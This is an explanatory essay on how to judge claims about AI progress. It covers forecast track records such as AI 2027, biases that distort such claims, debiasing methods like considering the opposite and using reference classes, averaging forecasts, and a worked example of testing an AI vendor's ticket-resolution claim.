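We can measure an error in timing when a forecast is detailed enough. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, a year's worth of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark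 of real programming problems, but the best score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, predicting $18 billion when the true figure was about $20 billion.

Many people read the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AI would take over in 2027. Its authors later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next three years 15%, and spreads the rest over later years. 2027 is her most likely year, but she thinks there is an 80% chance it won't happen then. Someone who hears only "2027" will think she is much more confident than she is.

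### Why people might underestimate progress

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate things that grow by multiplying. Suppose AI systems can do software tasks that take 1.5 hours, and that length doubles every six months. It grows by 1.5 hours in the first six months. Someone who expects it to keep growing by 1.5 hours every six months will predict 7.5-hour tasks after two years, but doubling leads to 24-hour tasks.

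Matthew Barnett, who took the other side of Caplan's bet, had once made this kind of mistake himself. According to the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones, such as a score above 90% on MATH, would happen by January 2026. In a later comment there, one of the two apparently wrote that he hadn't realized that "extrapolating past trends reveals that we are expected to lose" unless progress slowed a lot.

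A tendency to underestimate growth can't be the whole explanation. The tournament's forecasters expected far more carbon capture than there was. People who always underestimated growth would have expected too little. It also isn't safe to assume that every doubling trend will continue at the same rate, because trends can slow or stop. If the length of tasks started at 1.5 hours and doubled once a year instead of twice, it would reach 6 hours after two years instead of 24 hours.

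People may also give up on a machine too quickly after seeing it fail. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. They named this algorithm aversion. The parents who saw a chatbot's strange answers reacted similarly. The 2015 experiments tested whether people would use a machine now, so applying them to forecasts of AI progress is a guess. But someone who took a language model's miscount of the r's in "strawberry" as proof of a permanent limit would have forecast too little progress, since de Neufville notes that language models can now count them.

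Some people have reasons to want AI to fail, or to seem to have failed. *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models* describes one extreme view that treats language models as a big step towards human-level or even conscious machines, and another that dismisses them as tricks with no real cognitive abilities. It argues that wishful thinking, the illusion of understanding, and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash) may push people to either extreme.

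A translator may hope that machines will never translate well, and an investor may hope that they soon will. A critic who has said for years that language models can't reason might see one produce a new proof and decide that proofs don't require reasoning. An enthusiast whose predicted date has passed might decide that the prediction came true in some looser sense.

The paper argues that these biases could be at work but doesn't measure how often they are. It is also about what language models are rather than what they will do. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that a model understands nothing and that it will pass every exam next year. A deflationary view leads to a bad forecast only if the person assumes that a task requires understanding and concludes that the model can't do it.

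### Would it have worked to discount every bold claim?

A cautious listener might halve whatever enthusiasts predict. We can test this approach using a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where several AI-related measures would stand at the end of the year. Most followed AI closely, and half of the 421 expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and what a listener would have predicted by halving each expected increase.

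| Measure | Start | Forecast | Half the increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 71.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 48.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 42.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 21% | 40.7% |
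| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $10.4 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The listener who halved each predicted increase would have done worse than the enthusiasts on six of the seven measures. Only the last forecast was so high that halving the increase made it more accurate. The programming result is less clear, because a new model called o3 raised the starting score to 71.7% while the survey was under way. Halving the predicted increase from that score gives about 80%, which is almost exactly right.

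The listener was wrong to assume that enthusiasts always exaggerate. These people had a benchmark with a known score and recent trend, a date one year away, and a leaderboard that would show how well they did, all of which encourage accuracy. The prediction that AI will be smarter than any human in a year or two has none of these, and a listener who discounted it heavily would have done well. How much to discount a claim therefore depends more on the kind of claim and the speaker's record than on how bold it sounds.

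The opposite rule, raising every forecast because past forecasts were too low, is also unreliable. It would have helped in 2022, but it would have made little difference on two of the benchmarks above and made the programming forecast worse. Forecasters can also correct themselves, as the superforecasters seem to have done.

### From benchmark scores to the economy

High benchmark scores alone don't show what AI is doing in offices and factories. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are unusually tidy, because they give quick feedback and seldom require working on several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In METR's trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, even though the models did well on programming benchmarks of the time.

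A test score also measures one attempt at a task that somebody has already written down. An employer needs to know how often the system fails, who will notice the failures, what checking costs and whether using it is legal. Carbon capture may be similar, since machines that worked in trials still had to be built and paid for on a large scale.

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half, and revenue is some evidence of real use. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. So people don't overestimate everything about AI outside the laboratory. However, revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit. A firm may buy AI software because its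 competitors have, and find out later whether it saves any money.

The expert panel's forecasts of AI use are also lower than those of company heads. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Benchmark scores could rise sharply while people spend most of their working hours much as before.

### A forecast for 2027

One bold forecast can soon be tested. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better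 than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They take this to mean that AI by itself has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Extending recent trends gives dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their fuller model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

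The AI Futures Project changed its mind quickly. In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. At that time, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance under even their fastest model. They admit that the model was wrong but haven't settled on why.

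Good forecasters should change their forecasts after strong new evidence, so the revision itself should not count against them. But a group that was so surprised in three months has reason to give wide ranges, and much of the new forecast depends on a single estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks the update went in the right direction but perhaps too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also argues that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have changed them months earlier.

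In the spring, the expert panel forecast much slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, or about 20% overall (0.8 × 0.25). The AI Futures Project gives at least 35% to a more demanding milestone eleven years earlier. The panel answered before METR's report, but only a very large revision would close the gap.

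We can't tell from past forecasting scores which side to believe. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is evidence of skill at predicting benchmarks a year ahead. But in the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks.

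The end of 2027 may not settle the matter either. Outsiders can't easily observe which team a company would choose if it had to, so people could disagree about whether the researcher existed. Even a clear result would be weak evidence of who forecasts better. If one person says 60% and another 40%, the squared-error penalties will be 0.16 for whoever was on the right side and 0.36 for the other, a difference that luck could easily produce in a single outcome.

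## What helps people judge such claims better?

Listeners can improve their own judgement of a claim, for example by thinking of reasons it might be wrong. Other people can make claims easier to judge by keeping records of speakers' past claims or testing products. Most experiments study the first approach, and they usually measure how well people judge their own answers and forecasts rather than other people's claims. They are still relevant because listeners who can make a good estimate themselves depend less on the speaker.

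Davies and Roy-Stang list remedies for about twenty biases that could distort judgements about AI. For example, individuals can write down their reasons for a prediction and reread them after the outcome, and organizations can have staff consult each other about probabilities. In a repeat of a well-known test of the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone), 58% of people made the error, but only 17% did when they could consult two others. Knowing about a bias often helps less. For example, people who know that an irrelevant number can pull their estimates towards it are still affected.

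Davies and Roy-Stang did not test any of these remedies on judgements about AI, and most of the experiments they cite in support are about other subjects. They call for field tests in AI companies and government agencies. Some of the experiments described earlier are more directly relevant. Kloft and colleagues warned people about a sham AI system and made them show that they had understood the warning. This removed most of the increase in correct answers that people expected from the system, but the experiment tested only one warning about one imaginary product.

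### Looking for reasons to be wrong

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions and said how sure they were. Before answering ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one or two reasons.

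The table shows overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All they could find, for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One against their chosen answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One for it and one against it | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |
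| One for it | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |

The full list helped a lot, but took about three minutes a question. A single opposing reason helped much less. It clearly improved calibration, but the drop in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points could be due to chance. Supporting reasons made almost no difference, probably because people think of those anyway. Opposing reasons were hard to produce. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people asked for them because they mostly wrote supporting ones.

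Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a similar instruction, to consider the opposite, when people judged new evidence about social issues and when they checked their impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, it reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. However, *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), whose plan was reviewed before the results were known, found little evidence that considering the opposite made people less biased in choosing or judging information.

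Considering why they might fail did little to help lawyers judge their chances in real cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) had 481 American lawyers name a minimum goal for a case that was heading for trial and estimate their chance of reaching it. The researchers first asked 212 of them why they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3% whether or not they had been asked, and 57% of all the lawyers reached their goal. Perhaps the question had no effect because the lawyers already knew the weak points of their cases. Most blamed the facts, the judge or the jury, and only 3% of the first reasons they gave concerned their own skill or preparation.

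How people consider alternatives seems to matter. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, propose that explaining any plausible alternative helps, even if it isn't the exact opposite. But Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to produce ten thoughts about an alternative outcome considered it less likely, while those who produced two considered it more likely. People who struggle to find a tenth reason may conclude that the case is weak. Listing alternatives without explaining them can also backfire. In ten studies by Hu and Simmons (2023), people who gave a probability for every possible outcome usually became more overconfident about their prediction, apparently because this reinforced what they already believed.

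Someone who is sure that AI will, or won't, do most accounting by 2035 could therefore write two explanations of how the opposite might happen. Asking people instead to explain how the technology works makes them feel they understand less, but hasn't reliably moderated their opinions.

### Starting from similar cases

A listener can also ask how often similar claims came true before considering what is special about this one. Davies and Roy-Stang describe a version for project deadlines called reference class forecasting:

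1. Find earlier projects that resemble the new one.
2. Write down how long at least five of them took.
3. Use the median as the date by which the new project has a 50% chance of being finished.

If a supplier promises to install an AI system in four months, and five similar installations took 7, 9, 12, 15 and 30 months, the buyer should start from the median, 12 months. She can then adjust for real differences between her project and the others, such as a smaller office.

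The method is hard to apply to a technology with few precedents. A narrow class may contain only three similar cases, while a class with hundreds includes many that work differently. If all three earlier attempts failed, the fourth still has some chance of success. A rule from Laplace estimates it by adding one to the successes and two to the cases, which gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%. After thirty failures in a row, it gives 3%. The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely to begin with, so with only three cases the answer depends heavily on that assumption.

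Two reasonable reference classes can also give very different answers. Suppose the State of AI Report predicts that a chipmaker will buy an AI company for more than $10 billion within a year. The report graded itself 75% on its industry predictions and 38% on its investment predictions. The purchase belongs in both groups, so an enthusiast can honestly cite a base rate of 75% and a sceptic one of 38%.

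A listener who thinks both classes fit equally well could start at a little over 56%, but giving that figure without the two rates behind it would be misleading. She could also ask why predictions in each class failed. If investment predictions failed mainly because deals took longer than a year, and this deal is already awaiting approval, the lower figure is less relevant. Ideally, she should choose the classes before looking up their rates.

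### Training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project tested several remedies together. It was one of five university-based teams that competed to forecast political and economic events for the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, credits its success to three things. Training taught people about biases and how to use comparison classes and averages. Teams let them share information and discuss their reasoning. Tracking identified the top 2% of forecasters, and the project put them together in elite teams.

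Training and teamwork brought useful but moderate benefits. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that under an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues, which found that an hour of training halved overconfidence and that the effect lasted into the following year. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

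We don't know which parts of the training worked, so we can't tell from these results how much base rates help by themselves. The forecasters were also more intelligent and knew more about politics than most people, and they had volunteered to make forecasts for months. Skill in one subject may not carry over to another, and superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in 2022. Koriat and colleagues describe calibration training with 11 sessions of 200 questions. Nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and it didn't extend to a task with different content.

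*Categorical Confidence* (1983) suggests that successful remedies, including feedback and opposing reasons, may only help people by showing them which way to adjust their confidence ratings, without giving them a better sense of what they know. An overconfident person who learns to say 70% whenever she feels 90% sure will be better calibrated, but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

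### Averaging forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts takes little effort, and by the Brier score it can't do worse, on average, than picking one of them at random. If three people give an AI product a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of launching this year, their average forecast is 60%. If the product launches, their penalties are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22, while the penalty for the averaged forecast is only 0.16. If it doesn't launch, the individual penalties average 0.42, and the penalty for the averaged forecast is 0.36. Averaging reduces the penalty by 0.06 in both cases, which is the variance of the three forecasts, so it helps more when people disagree more.

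Averaging forecasts helps much less when the forecasters share the same error. If nine forecasters are each typically off by six years about when AI will reach some milestone, and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by two years (6/√9). If half the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as having read the same influential scenario, their average will typically be off by about 4.5 years. Adding a thousand more forecasters who had read that scenario would only reduce this to about 4.2 years.

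An average of forecasts can also be too cautious. If three people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, their average is 70%. Someone with all three pieces should be at about 93%, because the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 12.7 to 1). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd. A listener who has five published forecasts but no track record for any of the forecasters can still sensibly start with the plain average.

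### Making claims easier to check

Individuals have limited means of judging a claim when it has no date, the speaker has no track record and only the seller can test the product. Some remedies therefore change what speakers have to provide.

**Resolvable forecasts.** People need written forecasts partly because they misremember their own goals in their favour. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues called the lawyers back, 66% said they had reached their minimum goal, but 57% had reached the goal they originally stated. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends that staff record forecasts with probabilities before a decision, and cites a British government platform where thousands of civil servants do this anonymously. A company could replace "AI will transform our customer service" with "we're 70% sure that by 31 December half our customers will get their answer without speaking to a person".

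Published track records are useful only if forecasters' accuracy lasts, and in geopolitics it does. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over two years and found that skill was surprisingly consistent. Top performers usually slip back towards the average because some were just lucky, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that superforecasters didn't, two years running. Working in elite teams may have helped them stay ahead.

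A record also has to be long enough to test the speaker's confidence. Someone who claims 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 independent predictions right. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 74% chance. Twenty predictions therefore distinguish the two far better than three do. But if the record omits predictions that the speaker quietly dropped, even twenty are weak evidence.

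The weight-guessing experiments suggest that free feedback largely removes the advantage of sounding certain. When buyers can't easily test a product themselves, an independent tester can provide that feedback. The tester needs access to the product, freedom to publish bad results, and the kind of material that buyers have. Even a completely independent test of an AI-text detector on research abstracts would have been no use to a magazine.

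The FTC expects American advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them. Enforcing such a rule could make sellers' claims more informative. The salesman in the earlier example could raise a careful buyer's confidence in his claim only from 10% to 14%, because he would often make the claim even if it were false. If the rule cut the chance of his making the claim when it is false from 60% to 20%, her confidence should rise to 33%. Honest sellers would also gain, because buyers would have more reason to believe them. But the rule would do little about a founder's forecast for 2035 or a critic's claim that the product will never work, because it covers only what a product does now.

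### "Our agent completes 90% of support tickets"

Suppose a vendor makes this claim to Maria, who runs customer support for a furniture company. The product is an AI agent that answers customers' messages. Each request for help is called a ticket. The vendor, its customers and all the figures are invented.

Maria asks *what the vendor counted*. "Completed" means the agent closed the ticket, including when the customer gave up. She asks *on which cases*. The figure comes from one online shop that received 10,000 tickets, but the vendor left out the 4,000 that the agent passed to staff at the start. She asks *compared with what*, and learns that the shop's old automatic replies had solved 3,000 of a similar 10,000 tickets.

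| Way of counting | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, out of those the agent kept | 5,400 of 6,000 | 90% |
| Closed, out of all tickets | 5,400 of 10,000 | 54% |
| Closed, and the customer didn't return within a week | 4,500 of 10,000 | 45% |
| Improvement on the old automatic replies | 1,500 of 10,000 | 15 points |

The vendor's 90% figure is true, but the last two rows matter more for Maria. Solving an extra 1,500 tickets could save a lot of staff time, so the product may still be a good buy if wrong answers don't cost more than that time is worth.

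She also asks *who measured it*. The vendor measured it with its own software, at a customer it had chosen. She checks that nobody at the vendor was secretly helping the agent, as people did with Presto's drive-through orders. Finally, she asks *what would show the claim to be false*. The vendor agrees to a trial on 50 of her own tickets, drawn at random, with her staff judging the answers. The agent passes if it solves at least 20.

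Maria wants to know whether the agent is good enough for her company. For simplicity, she assumes that a good enough agent would solve 45% of her tickets and an inadequate one 30%. Three of the ten similar products she knows about turned out to be good enough, so she starts with a 30% probability that this one is too. She then updates her odds with each piece of evidence, as the buyer did with the salesman's claim.

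| Evidence | Chance if good enough | Chance if not | Maria's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor claims 90% | 90% | 75% | 34% |
| The other shop's figures show 45% solved | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| The agent passes the trial | 80% | 8.5% | 91% |

The most impressive-sounding claim changed her estimate least, because most vendors would say something similar about a poor product. The first two rows are her guesses, and she has to take the first claim into account when judging the second, since both come from the same vendor. The trial figures follow from her assumptions about the two kinds of agent. If the agent had failed the trial, her estimate would have dropped from 51% to 18%.

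Maria's colleague says that these agents never solve anything. She can ask him the same questions, such as which products he has in mind, which version he tried and what kind of ticket he tried it on. If he gives the agent a 5% chance of being good enough, a pass in the trial should raise his estimate to 33%. He could still reasonably decide not to buy it, but he would no longer have grounds to say that these agents never solve anything.

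### The cost of distrusting everything

Learning to spot exaggeration can also make people doubt honest claims. Researchers can detect this only if they test people on both true and false statements. Discernment is the difference between how often people believe the true statements and how often they believe the false ones.

Consider a buyer who believes 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones. After a course on AI washing, she believes 50% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A researcher who tested only false claims would call the course a success, but her discernment is still 20 points. Whether she makes fewer mistakes depends on the market:

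| Out of 100 claims | Judged correctly before the course | Judged correctly after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 true, 80 false | 54 | 66 |
| 80 true, 20 false | 66 | 54 |

Attempts to fight misinformation can have a similar effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but they also made accurate information less credible. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyses studies of online games that teach players how misinformation works. Players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines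 from false ones.

Calibration training carries a similar risk. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a study by Kelly and Mandel in which training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. It would be better to measure people's calibration first and then correct the error they make.

None of these studies used claims about AI. To test whether a remedy works on such claims, researchers would need to include products that work as advertised, forecasts that came true on time, and denials that turned out to be wrong. A course that taught buyers only about Workado, Air AI and Presto would give them no practice at recognizing an honest company, because all three were accused of exaggeration.
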